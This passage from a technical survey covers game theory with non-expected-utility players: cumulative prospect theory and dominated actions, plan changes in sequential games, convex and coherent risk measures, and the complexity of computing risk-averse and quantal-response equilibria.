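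An action is strictly dominated if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Metzger and Rieger claim that players with cumulative prospect theory preferences may choose such an action, and they keep the claim in the abstract of the version published in 2019. This result would be embarrassing, since economists adopted cumulative weighting so that their models would not predict that people choose dominated lotteries.

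In their example, a player's reference point is 7 and her opponent plays Left or Right with equal probability. Action T gives her 5 either way. Action B gives her 6 against Left and 7 against Right, so it strictly dominates T. Her weighting function assigns a weight of 0.354 to a probability of 1/2. The last two columns show the value of each action under two value functions.

| | Left | Right | v(x) = x | v(x) = x − 7 |
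|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | −2.00 |
| **B** | 6 | 7 | 4.60 | −0.35 |

Metzger and Rieger use v(x) = x, which makes T look better than B. Both of T's payoffs are losses, so its weights sum to 1. B has one loss and one payoff that counts as a gain, so its weights sum to 0.707, which lowers its value by about 2 units.

That problem comes from the choice of v. Their assumptions require the value function to be continuous and increasing, concave above the reference point and convex below it, but, unlike the standard theory, they don't require it to be zero at the reference point. With v(x) = x − 7, T is worth −2 and B about −0.35, so the player chooses B. Under expected utility, subtracting 7 from every value would not affect the choice, but here it takes 7 from T and only 0.707 × 7 = 4.95 from B. Counting losses more heavily widens the gap in B's favour.

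The reversal also disappears in every other game, provided v(r) = 0 and the player compares both actions from the same reference point. For every t, a dominating action is at least as likely to bring a gain worth more than t and no more likely to bring a loss worse than t. V is therefore at least as high for the dominating action, and strictly higher if w⁺ and w⁻ are strictly increasing. Phade and Anantharam, who set v(r) = 0, find that players never use strictly dominated actions, even with a mediator. Di Gaetano and colleagues checked dominance in two-by-two games case by case, including games that mix gains and losses. The published claim holds only for a version of the theory that does not require v(r) = 0.

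The condition about a common reference point matters because a player whose reference point can move may choose a dominated action. An example is the player who could have 2 for certain but keeps a small chance of getting 1 so that her expectations stay low. She would have the same motive without any weighting of probabilities.

### Domination by a mixture

Metzger and Rieger's second case does not depend on the zero point. The reference point is 0, the opponent again plays Left or Right with equal probability, and utility is linear in money.

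| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 3 |

Tossing a coin between Top and Bottom pays 1.5 on average against either move, so the mix dominates Middle in expected money. The player values Top and Bottom at 3w(1/2) each and, in a mixed-action model, values the mix at the same amount. She prefers Middle whenever w(1/2) is below 1/3. Their illustration uses Tversky and Kahneman's function with an exponent of 1/3, for which w(1/2) is about 0.198 and the mix is worth 0.60. (The paper misstates the sum of the two weights as 0.79. It is about 0.40, and only the smaller figure supports the conclusion.)

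An exponent of 1/3 bends the function far more than the estimated exponents do. With this function, players prefer Middle only when the exponent is below about 0.47. At the median estimate of 0.61, w(1/2) is 0.42, so the mix is worth 1.26. A pessimist with w(p) = p² prefers Middle, since the mix is worth 0.75 to her.

But whether the coin selects Top or Bottom, she faces an even chance of 3 or nothing. Many cautious people would choose Middle, which pays a sure 1, over that gamble. So would an expected-utility player with square-root utility, who gets an expected utility of 0.87 from the gamble and 1 from Middle. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, so by choosing Middle she gives up expected money for safety but does not pass up a sure gain.

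Metzger and Rieger reply that this is not risk aversion, because the value function is linear and the effect comes from how the player ranks payoffs. They add that the table could list values instead of money. An expected-utility player indeed never chooses an action that a mixture dominates in utility. But in the dual theory w is the attitude to risk, so their reply amounts to reserving the term "risk aversion" for the shape of v. Loss aversion alone can have the same effect. Shalev gives a game in which players with λ = 1 choose a sure 0.4 in equilibrium over two actions whose even mix pays 0.5 on average, because they value such a gamble at only 1/3.

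### The older theory in games

Metzger and Rieger prove that under the original prospect theory of 1979, which weights each probability separately, players never choose an action that another pure action strictly dominates. This is because a player weights each combination of the others' moves, and the weight is the same for all her actions.

Suppose an opponent has ten equally likely moves. One action pays a different amount against each, from 90 to 99, and another always pays 100. With an exponent of 0.61, a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.186. A person comparing the actions as lotteries would value the first at 176 and the second at 100, and so choose the dominated one. In the game, the payoff of 100 appears in all ten columns and is weighted once in each, so the player values the second action at 186 and chooses it.

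A player may prefer an action to a mixture that dominates it in expected money. In the game with Top, Middle and Bottom, a player who values x at x^α prefers Middle to the mixture when α is below about 0.63. Metzger and Rieger show that in every such case an expected-utility player with the same value function v would make the same choice against at least one pure strategy of the opponent, so the preference comes from the curvature of v and not from the probability weighting. This cannot happen when all payoffs are losses, because v is convex there. They conclude that original prospect theory may be mathematically preferable for games, and they cite experiments by Michael Birnbaum and others in which people regularly chose dominated lotteries, which original prospect theory allows and the cumulative version does not.

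The first part of that conclusion looks weaker once cumulative weighting no longer produces dominated choices. The older theory also has a defect in games, since its predictions depend on how the modeller lists the opponent's moves. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to play Left or Right. Safe gives the player 1 in either case, while Risky gives 2.2 against Left and nothing against Right. With an exponent of 0.61, the player values Safe at 0.84 and Risky at 0.93, and plays Risky. Now split Right into two moves, each with a probability of 1/4 and the same payoffs as Right. Their weights of 0.29 each add up to more than the old 0.42, so the value of Safe rises to 1.00 while Risky stays at 0.93, and the player switches to Safe. Under cumulative weighting, Safe is worth 1 and Risky 0.93 in both versions, because the player first adds up the probabilities of moves that give the same payoff.

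## Sequential games and private information

In the games so far, every player chooses before learning how any of the uncertainty turns out. Players often choose again later, when they know more, and a player with a nonlinear w may then reject her original plan.

### A change of plan

Suppose Row has the convex weighting function w(p) = p/(2 − p). With probability 1/2 the game ends at once and she gets nothing. Otherwise she chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and an 80% chance of 1.4.

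| | Sure 1 | 80% chance of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value beforehand** | w(0.5) × 1 = 0.333 | w(0.4) × 1.4 = 0.350 |
| **Value on arrival** | 1 | w(0.8) × 1.4 = 0.933 |

Beforehand she plans to gamble, but if she reaches the decision she takes the sure 1, even though her plan already took that possibility into account. This is the common-ratio effect in a sequential choice. Halving the probabilities multiplies the value of the sure amount by 0.333 and the value of the gamble by 0.375. With these payoffs, she plans to gamble whenever her chance of reaching the decision is below 0.75.

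A player with a power weighting function, w(p) = pᵏ, would not change her plan here. Because w(qp) = w(q) × w(p), a chance q of reaching the decision multiplies the value of both options by w(q) and keeps their order. No other continuous weighting function has this property. However, it ensures that she keeps her plan only if missing the decision pays the lowest amount. Suppose missing it pays 3 instead of nothing, and Row has w(p) = p². Beforehand she values the plan to gamble at 1.53 and the plan to take the sure 1 at 1.50. On arrival she values the gamble at 0.90 and the sure amount at 1, so she switches to the sure amount.

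Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, distinguish two properties that Row cannot combine. Under dynamic consistency, a player's actual choices agree with the plan she would pick if she had to commit to one at the start. Under consequentialism, her choice at any point does not depend on risks that have already been resolved. Suppose a consequentialist prefers lottery L to lottery M when she reaches a choice between them. Her preference does not depend on how likely she was to reach that choice, or on the lottery N she would otherwise have faced. If she is also dynamically consistent, she prefers the plan that leads to L or N over the plan that leads to M or N. If she also cares only about final probabilities, she treats these plans as a mixture of L with N and a mixture of M with N, so her preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Peter Hammond developed this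 argument in the 1980s as a defence of expected utility. A player with a nonlinear w therefore has to give up dynamic consistency, consequentialism or the reduction of compound lotteries to final probabilities.

### Ways to deal with the change

Suppose Column has a market worth 1 to him, and Row can compete for it. Column first offers her money to stay out. If she refuses, she wins with probability 1/2 and then chooses between the sure 1 and the 80% chance of 1.4. If she loses, she gets nothing and Column keeps the market. Column cares only about expected value, so he would pay up to 0.5, but wants to offer the smallest sum Row will accept. The usual way to find this sum is backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back to the start. Row again has w(p) = p/(2 − p).

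| How Row deals with the change of plan | Her choice if she wins | Smallest offer she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Does not foresee it | Sure 1 | 0.350 |
| Commits to the plan | Gamble | 0.350 |
| Foresees it and plans around it | Sure 1 | 0.333 |
| Treats her later self as another player | Sure 1 | 0.333 |
| Updates her preferences so that the plan holds | Gamble | 0.350 |

If Row does not foresee the change, she refuses an offer of 0.34 because she expects to gamble. She then takes the sure 1 if she wins, carrying out a plan that she valued at only 0.333. To predict her refusal, Column has to know what she wrongly expects to do later rather than what she will do.

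A Row who commits to the plan chooses once, at the start, and a contract or her own resolve holds her to it. Backward induction gives the wrong answer for her because it solves the last decision in isolation and picks the sure 1. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, distinguishes a person who needs an outside device to keep to her plan from one who keeps to it unaided. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls keeping to the plan unaided resolute choice, and argues that it is feasible when the earlier and later selves both gain from it. Both gain when the offer is 0.34. The earlier Row has a plan worth 0.35, and the Row who has won holds a gamble worth 0.933 instead of the 0.34 she would otherwise have had. But once she has won, she would gain still more by breaking the plan.

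Economists call the third response consistent planning. Row discards every plan that she knows she would not carry out and picks the best of the rest. She can use backward induction, but at each step she must carry back the lottery that her later choice produces, because the lottery's certainty equivalent is not enough to value the whole plan. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) derives a person's later preferences from their ranking of whole decision trees, which gives consistent planning a basis in observable behaviour.

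Consistent planning can lead to a dominated choice. Suppose that, instead of a sum of money, Column offers Row a ticket with a 39% chance of 1.4. She values the ticket at 0.339 and competing at 0.333, so she takes the ticket, even though competing and then gambling would have given her a 40% chance of the same prize. She also has a reason to avoid free information. She would pay up to 0.017 to choose between the sure 1 and the gamble before learning whether she had won, because that choice would bind her.

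The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra analysed sequential choice by treating each decision point as a separate player. This leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium from every point of the game onwards. The result is the same as under consistent planning unless the later player is indifferent. If the sure amount were 14/15, Row would be indifferent between it and the gamble when she reached the choice. A single planner could break the tie in favour of the gamble, because beforehand she values it at 0.350 and the sure amount at 0.311, but a separate later player has no reason to do so.

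Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism instead. He argues that a player with a nonlinear w should still count the risks she has run, as she did beforehand. After winning, Row keeps the lost half of the probability in her calculation, compares 0.350 with 0.333 again, and gambles without needing willpower. In Machina's best-known example, a mother with one gift and two children prefers tossing a coin to giving the gift to either child outright. The child who loses asks for another toss, and she answers that he has had his chance. The same reasoning would let a risk-seeking Row obey her coin without a binding device.

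Machina's approach rules out solving the last decision in isolation, because Row's choice depends on the risks she faced earlier. If she had a 50% chance of winning, she gambles, and if she had an 80% chance, she takes the sure payoff of 1. In a longer game, her final choice would depend on how likely Column was to make each move available to him earlier, including those he did not make.

Experiments on individual choice favour the responses that keep consequentialism. Etchart-Vincent cites studies from 1998 and 2000 in which subjects mostly satisfied consequentialism but systematically violated dynamic consistency. Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, reports that a 2012 experiment with Ellsberg-style bets, where the two properties made conflicting predictions, also found more support for consequentialism than for dynamic consistency.

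Row could also drop the reduction of compound lotteries and apply w at each stage, as the players of Dekel, Safra and Segal do. She then values the plan to gamble at 0.333 × 0.933 = 0.311 and the plan to take the sure 1 at 0.333, so she never changes her mind, and ordinary backward induction with certainty equivalents works. But her values for whole plans no longer follow a rank-dependent formula, which Sarin and Wakker prove would require her to follow expected utility at every stage except the last. This is because a payoff's rank depends on all the other payoffs in the lottery, including those in branches she does not reach, whereas backward induction values each branch on its own. If Row met this condition, she would weight only the final gamble and would refuse any offer below 0.5. Players who judge by the worst case over a set of probabilities do not need this condition, provided the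 set contains every combination of the probabilities allowed at each stage.

### Plans that hold without expected utility

Andrés Perea's *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* (2025) studies these questions without assuming lotteries over money or a weighting function. In his model, each player has a conditional preference relation, which ranks her own strategies for every belief she might have about her opponents' strategies. Perea identifies basic conditions on this relation that guarantee dynamic consistency. He also gives conditions that guarantee that a sequentially optimal strategy exists, meaning one that is optimal at each point where the player may have to choose, given her beliefs there. Expected utility implies these conditions but is much stronger, and some players whose preferences do not fit expected utility satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

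A simple condition shows how this is possible. Suppose that whenever a player likes strategy A at least as much as strategy B under two beliefs, and strictly more under one of them, she prefers A under every mixture of the two. Let A and B differ only at a decision she may not reach. She likes them equally if she is sure she will not reach it, and prefers one of them, say A, if she is sure she will. The condition implies that she prefers A whenever her probability of reaching the decision is between zero and one, so her plan agrees with her later choice.

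Row with w(p) = p/(2 − p) violates this condition. She prefers the sure 1 when she is certain to win and is indifferent when she is certain to lose, but she prefers the gamble when the chances are even. She also has no sequentially optimal strategy when Column offers 0.34, because refusing and then gambling is not optimal after she wins, and every other strategy is worse when judged from the start. Row with w(p) = p² satisfies the condition in Safe or Risky, because she switches from Safe to Risky only once as the chance of Left rises.

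*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) uses "consequentialism" in another sense, which requires only that a player rank two strategies by the probabilities of the consequences they lead to. A rank-dependent player who cares only about money meets this requirement, even if she changes her plan when she reaches a later decision point.

### Before and after learning one's type

In many games each player learns something private, called her type, before she acts. A bidder, for example, knows how much she values the painting on sale. In the standard model, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, chance draws the types from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player sees only her own. An analyst can look for equilibria in which each player chooses before the draw, picking a plan with an action for every type, or in which each type chooses her own action after the draw. For expected-utility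 players, the value of a plan is the average of its values to the types, so a plan is optimal exactly when every type's action is optimal, and the two analyses give the same equilibria.

Crawford noted in 1990 that this equivalence is in doubt without expected utility. Row's change of plan is an example. Suppose she is strong or weak with equal probability. If she is weak, she gets nothing. If she is strong, she chooses between the sure 1 and the 80% chance of 1.4. Column wins a prize if he guesses what a strong Row will do. In equilibrium, he guesses that she gambles if she chooses her plan before the draw, and that she takes the sure 1 if she chooses after it.

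Ellis proves that, under certain assumptions, requiring the two standpoints to agree makes each player treat uncertainty about types as an expected-utility player would. He assumes that every combination of types is possible, that all players are dynamically consistent and consequentialist, and that, before learning their types, they have the same attitude to uncertainty and differ only in their tastes for outcomes. Each player's own consistency requires her to value what happens to each of her types separately. Because the others share her attitude, she must also value what happens to each of their types separately, and only a sum over all combinations of types meets both requirements.

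Ellis finds that nearly all the models of auctions and multi-player mechanisms with ambiguity-averse players violate one of his assumptions. This matters for design because a player might decline a mechanism before learning her type, yet be willing to take part once she learns it, whatever it is. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) gives an example in which a strategy that is optimal at the start is no longer optimal when the player comes to move, so analysing the game as a tree and as a table of strategies leads to different conclusions. Restricting the players' sets of beliefs solves the problem in that example, but not in every game in which players remember their own past moves and information.

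Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, replies that theorists test dynamic consistency on the wrong decision tree. In his example, an investor may hear whether a drug trial went badly. If she thinks that the company might also say nothing, she is planning for a contingency that the theorist's tree omits, and her later preference need not contradict her earlier one. This reply works for unknown probabilities and open-ended information, but not for Row, who knows every branch of her tree and its probability.

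### Players who revise their risk attitude

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) studies the two standpoints for players who minimise losses. Each player has a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, that is known to all players. A player first averages her loss over all the players' randomising, then applies her risk measure to how this average varies with the types. Because her own mixing can hedge against the types, an average of two best mixed strategies is also a best mixed strategy. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives an equilibrium from either standpoint.

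In Liu's example, two players each have type G or H, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each player has two actions, S and D, and judges a plan by the average loss in the worst two-thirds of cases. Suppose one player plays D as type G and S as type H. The table gives the other player's losses and how each of her types values them.

| Type and action | Loss if opponent is G | Loss if opponent is H | Worst two-thirds | After revision |
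|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G plays S** | 52 | 28 | 46 | 42.4 |
| **G plays D** | 59 | 11 | 47 | 39.8 |
| **H plays S** | 59 | 7 | 46 | 59 |
| **H plays D** | 60 | 0 | 45 | 60 |

Before learning her type, the player's best plan is the same as the opponent's, which is to play D as type G and S as type H. This plan has a risk of 47.0, and since the game is symmetric, both players using it is an equilibrium. After learning her type, she prefers the opposite action, because S has a lower risk for G (46 against 47) and D has a lower risk for H (45 against 46). Yet the plan that combines these two choices has a risk of 49.0 before she learns her type, the highest of her four pure plans. The game has three pure-strategy equilibria before the types are known and four afterwards, with only two in common.

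Liu's risk-revising players keep to the plan by changing their risk measures when they learn their types. Under the equilibrium plan, the player loses 59, 11, 59 or 7 with equal probability. The worst two-thirds of cases contain both losses of 59 and two-thirds of the cases with a loss of 11, so they include five-sixths of type G's cases and half of type H's. Type G now averages over the worst five-sixths of her cases, and type H over the worst half of hers. As a result, G prefers D and H prefers S, as planned (last column of the table). As in Machina's updating, each type's attitude to risk depends on what would have happened to the other type.

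The revision works only if it starts from the right plan. If the player had derived her new risk measures from always playing D against an opponent who plays S as G and D as H, both types would again reject the equilibrium plan. Liu proves that if a plan is an equilibrium for types who revise from it, it was also an equilibrium before they learned their types. The converse requires two conditions. First, every type must have some weight in the worst cases, because otherwise the plan's risk beforehand does not depend on what that type does. Second, a type who prefers plan A to plan B under the measure revised from B must also prefer A under the measure revised from A. Liu notes that, without special constructions, the expected loss and the single worst case are the only risk measures of this kind that never need revising.

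An observer could mistake these risk-averse players for risk-neutral players with different beliefs. In the example, a risk-neutral player would choose the equilibrium plan if she assigned probabilities 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 0 to the combinations GG, GH, HG and HH, where the first letter is her own type. Her opponent would need the same numbers with his own type first, so the two would disagree about the probability that she is G and he is H. Conversely, Liu proves that any equilibrium of risk-neutral players whose beliefs do not fit a common distribution is also an equilibrium of risk-averse players who share one. However, the proof chooses a risk measure to fit each type's belief and losses, so the measures need not correspond to any recognisable attitude to risk.

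## Risk measures and the computation of equilibria

Liu's players evaluate their losses with a risk measure instead of a weighting function. Computer scientists and operations researchers who study risk-averse players mostly use risk measures too. Only some risk measures are equivalent to weighting functions, and this difference affects whether an equilibrium exists and how hard it is to find.

### Monetary, convex and coherent measures

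A risk measure gives a random loss a single number. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, sort these measures by four properties. For payoffs instead of losses, with V(X) as the value of a random payoff X, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if X never pays less than Y, then V(X) ≥ V(Y).
- Cash invariance: adding a sure amount c to X adds exactly c to its value.
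- Convexity: owning a share λ of X and a share 1 − λ of Y is worth at least λV(X) + (1 − λ)V(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every payment by t > 0 multiplies the value by t.

A monetary risk measure has the first two properties, a convex one has the first three, and a coherent one has all four. The name "convexity" comes from the version for losses, where the inequality is reversed. Convexity concerns pooling payments, as when someone puts half her stake on heads and half on tails, rather than tossing a coin to decide which of two lotteries to hold.

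The dual-theory value is monetary and positively homogeneous for every w. If w is convex, the value is also the lowest expected payoff over a fixed set of probability distributions, which makes it coherent. Curved utility usually breaks cash invariance. For example, a player with square-root utility finds an even chance of 3 or nothing as good as a sure 0.75. If every payment rises by 1, her certainty equivalent rises by 1.5, to 2.25. Only linear and exponential utility functions keep cash invariance.

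### One lottery, several values

The lottery that pays 0, 10 or 30 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 shows how the common measures differ. Mean-semideviation subtracts from the mean a multiple γ of the average shortfall below it, with γ between 0 and 1. Mean-variance subtracts a multiple c of the variance. Entropic risk gives the value

```
V(X) = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)]
```

which is the certainty equivalent of a player with exponential utility. A larger θ means more caution.

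| Measure | Value | Value if every payment doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 12.50 | 25.00 |
| CVaR, worst half | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Half expected value, half CVaR | 8.75 | 17.50 |
| Dual theory, w(p) = p² | 6.88 | 13.75 |
| Mean-semideviation, γ = 1 | 8.13 | 16.25 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 8.07 | 11.45 |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.05 | 6.56 | 1.25 |

CVaR is a transformation of the distribution function, and so is any average of CVaRs at different levels, because averaging their weighting functions gives another weighting function. Conversely, every continuous convex w is such an average. For w(p) = p², the average is over the CVaRs of the worst fraction a of outcomes, for all a from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to a.

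Entropic risk and mean-variance cannot be transformations of this kind, since a dual-theory player's value always doubles when the payments double, and theirs generally does not. Mean-semideviation does double, but it is not a transformation of this kind either. With γ = 1, a chance p of winning x has mean px and average shortfall p(1 − p)x, so its value is p²x. The only weighting function that gives these values is w(p) = p², but under it the three-payoff lottery is worth 6.88, while its mean-semideviation value is 8.13.

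Mean-variance is not a monetary risk measure. In the example, raising the payoff of 30 to 31 lowers the value from 6.56 to 6.37, because the penalty for the extra variance exceeds the gain in the mean. Entropic risk is convex but not coherent. The other measures in the table are coherent.

### An adversary who pays a penalty

Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied proved in 2002 that every convex risk measure has the same underlying form. When the payoff can take finitely many values, a measure is convex exactly when

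```
V(X) = min over q of { E_q[X] + D(q) }
```

for some penalty function D, where q ranges over all probability distributions. The player acts as if an adversary chose the probabilities to hurt her but had to pay her D(q) for choosing q. Usually D is some distance between q and the true probabilities, so that a small distortion is cheap and a large one expensive.

For entropic risk, the penalty is 1/θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q ln(q/p) over the outcomes. The adversary does best by multiplying each true probability by exp(−θx) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) gives this formula. Applying it to the example lottery yields the last row of the following table.

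| Measure | Adversary's probabilities of 0, 10 and 30 | Expected payoff under them | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst half | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| w(p) = p² | 0.44, 0.50, 0.06 | 6.88 | 0 | 6.88 |
| Mean-semideviation, γ = 1 | 0.31, 0.63, 0.06 | 8.13 | 0 | 8.13 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 0.56, 0.41, 0.03 | 4.96 | 3.11 | 8.07 |

Coherent measures either exclude a distribution or allow it without penalty, as in the worst case for a convex w. With CVaR at one half, for example, the adversary may at most double any probability. With an entropic measure, the adversary may choose any probabilities for the payments 0, 10 and 30, but incurs a penalty. Because the penalty does not grow with the payments and the damage does, a player with an entropic measure becomes relatively more cautious as stakes rise.

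### Equilibrium for players with risk measures

In a risk-sensitive equilibrium, each player has a risk measure, and no player can raise her own value by changing her mixed strategy while the others keep theirs. The definition also needs a rule for how the measure treats the player's own randomising. One rule combines her randomising with the other players' and applies the measure to the resulting lottery, as in committed mixing. Another values each of her actions separately and averages the values over her mixed strategy. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, call this "action-dependent" risk aversion, and with CVaR it leads to the mixed-action equilibrium. Under their "aggregate" rule, the player averages her payoff over her own mixed strategy for each combination of the others' actions, then applies the measure.

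The choice of rule matters in the game Safe or Risky. Suppose Row is cautious and Column cares only about expected value. Row must then play Risky half the time in equilibrium. The table gives the chance that Column plays Left under each rule.

| Row's measure | One lottery | Action by action | Own mix averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst half | none | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Mean-semideviation, γ = 1 | none | 0.577 | 0.577 |
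| Entropic, θ = 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.691 |

With CVaR and mean-semideviation, the row player dislikes tossing a coin between two actions she likes equally, and no equilibrium exists under the one-lottery rule. Entropic risk is an exception because exponential utility satisfies the independence axiom, so Nash's theorem applies.

Under the aggregate rule, an entropic Row strictly prefers to mix. Playing Risky half the time is treated as a gamble that pays 2 against Left and 0.5 against Right, and its risk lowers her valuation by less than half as much as the risk of playing Risky all the time. She wants to play Risky exactly half the time when Column plays Left 69.1% of the time. She then values her position at 1.27, compared with 1 for Safe alone. This depends on treating her own randomization as averaging that adds no risk, which makes sense if she plays many rounds while Column's move stays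 the same. It is harder to defend for a single round, in which she gets 3, 1 or 0.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists under both the action-dependent and the aggregate rule when the measures are convex and their penalties continuous. For any fixed choice by the adversary, the player's payoff is linear in her own mixed strategy. Under the aggregate rule, her value is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, and an average of two best strategies is also a best strategy. The action-dependent value is linear. The standard fixed-point argument therefore applies under both rules.

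### Why finding an equilibrium can be hard

In 2010 Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou studied players who are averse to all randomness, including their own. In almost all games, such players have no equilibrium in which anyone mixes, so any equilibrium must be pure, and there may be none. Crawford's small zero-sum game was an early example. They also showed that for several ways of valuing risk, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody expects a fast general method of finding one. Marios Mavronicolas and Burkhard Monien later studied players who minimise their expected cost plus a term for risk, such as the variance or the standard deviation. For these players, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even in games with two players and in games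 where each player has two strategies.

If players average over their own mix, an equilibrium exists, but it may be hard to compute. For expected-value players in two-player games, finding one is complete for the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, guaranteed by an argument much like a fixed-point theorem, but computer scientists doubt that a fast general method for finding it exists. Gangwani and Sinha study players who are cautious only about uncertainty from outside the game and who apply CVaR, mean-deviation or mean-semideviation to a finite set of payoff samples. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for all three measures, as it is without risk aversion.

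A two-player game with rational payoffs has a Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities, but with these risk measures, some of these games have only equilibria that involve irrational numbers. Gangwani and Sinha place the problem of computing an exact equilibrium in FIXP, a larger class that covers exact fixed points of functions built from ordinary arithmetic and maxima. With three or more players the problem is FIXP-complete, as it is for ordinary games.

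They also prove that approximate equilibria exist in which each player chooses at random from a list of actions, with repeats allowed. The length of the list grows only with the logarithm of the numbers of players, actions and samples, so a computer can search through the lists instead of all mixed strategies. However, the constants are large. For two players with ten actions each, 100 samples and an error of 0.1 on payoffs between 0 and 1, the guarantee needs lists of about 79,000 entries.

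Risk aversion can also remove the structure that makes a game easy to solve. Two-player zero-sum games have fast solution methods because one player's gain is the other's loss, but an example by Mazumdar and colleagues shows that this opposition can disappear when players are risk-averse. In a version of matching pennies, Column pays Row 1 if the sides match and nothing otherwise. Both players use entropic risk under the aggregate rule, with θ = 10 for Row and θ = 1 for Column, and Column shows heads 30% of the time. If Row raises her chance of heads from 20% to 40%, her average payoff falls from 0.62 to 0.54, but her value rises from 0.32 to 0.49 because her new mix earns at least 0.4 on average against either side, up from 0.2. Column's value also rises, from −0.63 to −0.56, so both players prefer the change.

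### Caution combined with noise

Mazumdar and colleagues found that equilibria can be computed efficiently in every finite game if players are both risk-averse and somewhat noisy. The noise comes from quantal response, a model in which players choose better actions more often but not always. In the logit version, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(V/ε), where V is the action's value and ε is the noise level. If Column plays Left half the time, a Row player with entropic risk and θ = 1 values Risky at 0.64 and Safe at 1. She plays Risky 33% of the time when ε is 0.5 and 3% of the time when ε is 0.1.

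The player would make the same choices without noise if she received a small bonus for spreading her probabilities across actions. In the logit version, the bonus is ε times the entropy of her mix. Another common version uses ε times the sum of the logarithms of her probabilities. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each player's mix maximises her risk-adjusted value plus this bonus, given the others' mixes. If, in Safe or Risky, Row values her actions one by one with θ = 1, Column is risk-neutral, and both have logit noise of ε = 0.5, then Row plays Risky 41% of the time and Column plays Left 59% of the time. Without noise, they would do so 50% and 66.5% of the time.

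An equilibrium of this kind always exists. To find one quickly, Mazumdar and colleagues require the players' caution and noise to be large enough together. In the aggregate version with two players, entropic risk and the logarithmic bonus, the condition is

```
ε₁τ₁ × ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1
```

where τ is their symbol for the caution parameter θ. The same condition applies to the logit bonus if the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its two arguments swapped. It contains no payoffs, so it holds for all games or for none. Changing the currency makes no difference either, because rescaling money multiplies ε by the factor by which it divides τ.

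However, the condition is demanding. The table shows how cautious two identical players with the logarithmic bonus must be at each level of noise.

| Noise ε | Chance of choosing the better of two sure payoffs that differ by 1 | Least caution τ | Value of an even chance of 3 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 5 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 10 | 0.07 |

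To meet the condition, players who rarely make mistakes must be so cautious that they nearly ignore the chance of winning. In the limit of extreme caution, they play their maximin strategies, which were already easy to compute. A risk-neutral player has τ = 0 and never meets the condition, however noisy she is, so the guarantee does not cover the example in which Column is risk-neutral. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the equilibria of some games that fail it are easy to compute for other reasons.

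The proof turns the imagined adversaries into real players, so a two-player game becomes a four-player game in which each adversary chooses the probabilities that hurt her player. The Nash equilibria of this larger game give exactly the equilibria of the original. Each player then uses a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds does about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play from which no player gains by deciding in advance to use a fixed strategy. In most games this is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium.

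In a two-player game, each player's payoff and penalty terms are the negative of her adversary's, so they sum to zero and only the terms for spreading probabilities remain. Under the condition on ε and τ, a weighted sum of these remaining terms is convex, and the players' average strategies then form an equilibrium. Games with more than two players need a stronger condition, which is that each player's noise must outweigh the sum of terms that depend on the other players' caution.

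Mazumdar and colleagues ran the method on thirteen two-by-two games from laboratory experiments, twelve by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura and one by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey. They used 10,000 steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each mix a small step in the direction that improves it. For each game, some parameter values in the tractable region reproduced the subjects' average play to within 1%. This test is not very demanding, because a two-by-two game supplies only two frequencies to match and the model has up to four parameters, two per player. The result shows that tractable equilibria can resemble human play, but not that the model would predict play in a new game.

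The approach extends to Markov games, in which the players' actions also affect the probabilities of which game they play next. The algorithm works backwards from the last round, replacing the future at each step by its risk-adjusted value. Applying the measure round by round avoids a problem that arises when a player applies w once to the whole game, which is that the player may want to change plans partway through. The guarantee requires a finite number of rounds. If the players have to estimate the transitions from samples, the number of samples needed grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions, so it rises steeply with the number of players.

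### Commitment and games on graphs

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower observes it before responding. When players maximize expected value, the follower always has a pure best response, so solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions finds the best commitment. In Sinha's model, players apply convex risk measures to uncertainty about the environment and average over both players' mixing. A follower may then strictly prefer to mix, for example between an action that does well in rain and one that does well in sunshine, so checking only pure responses fails.

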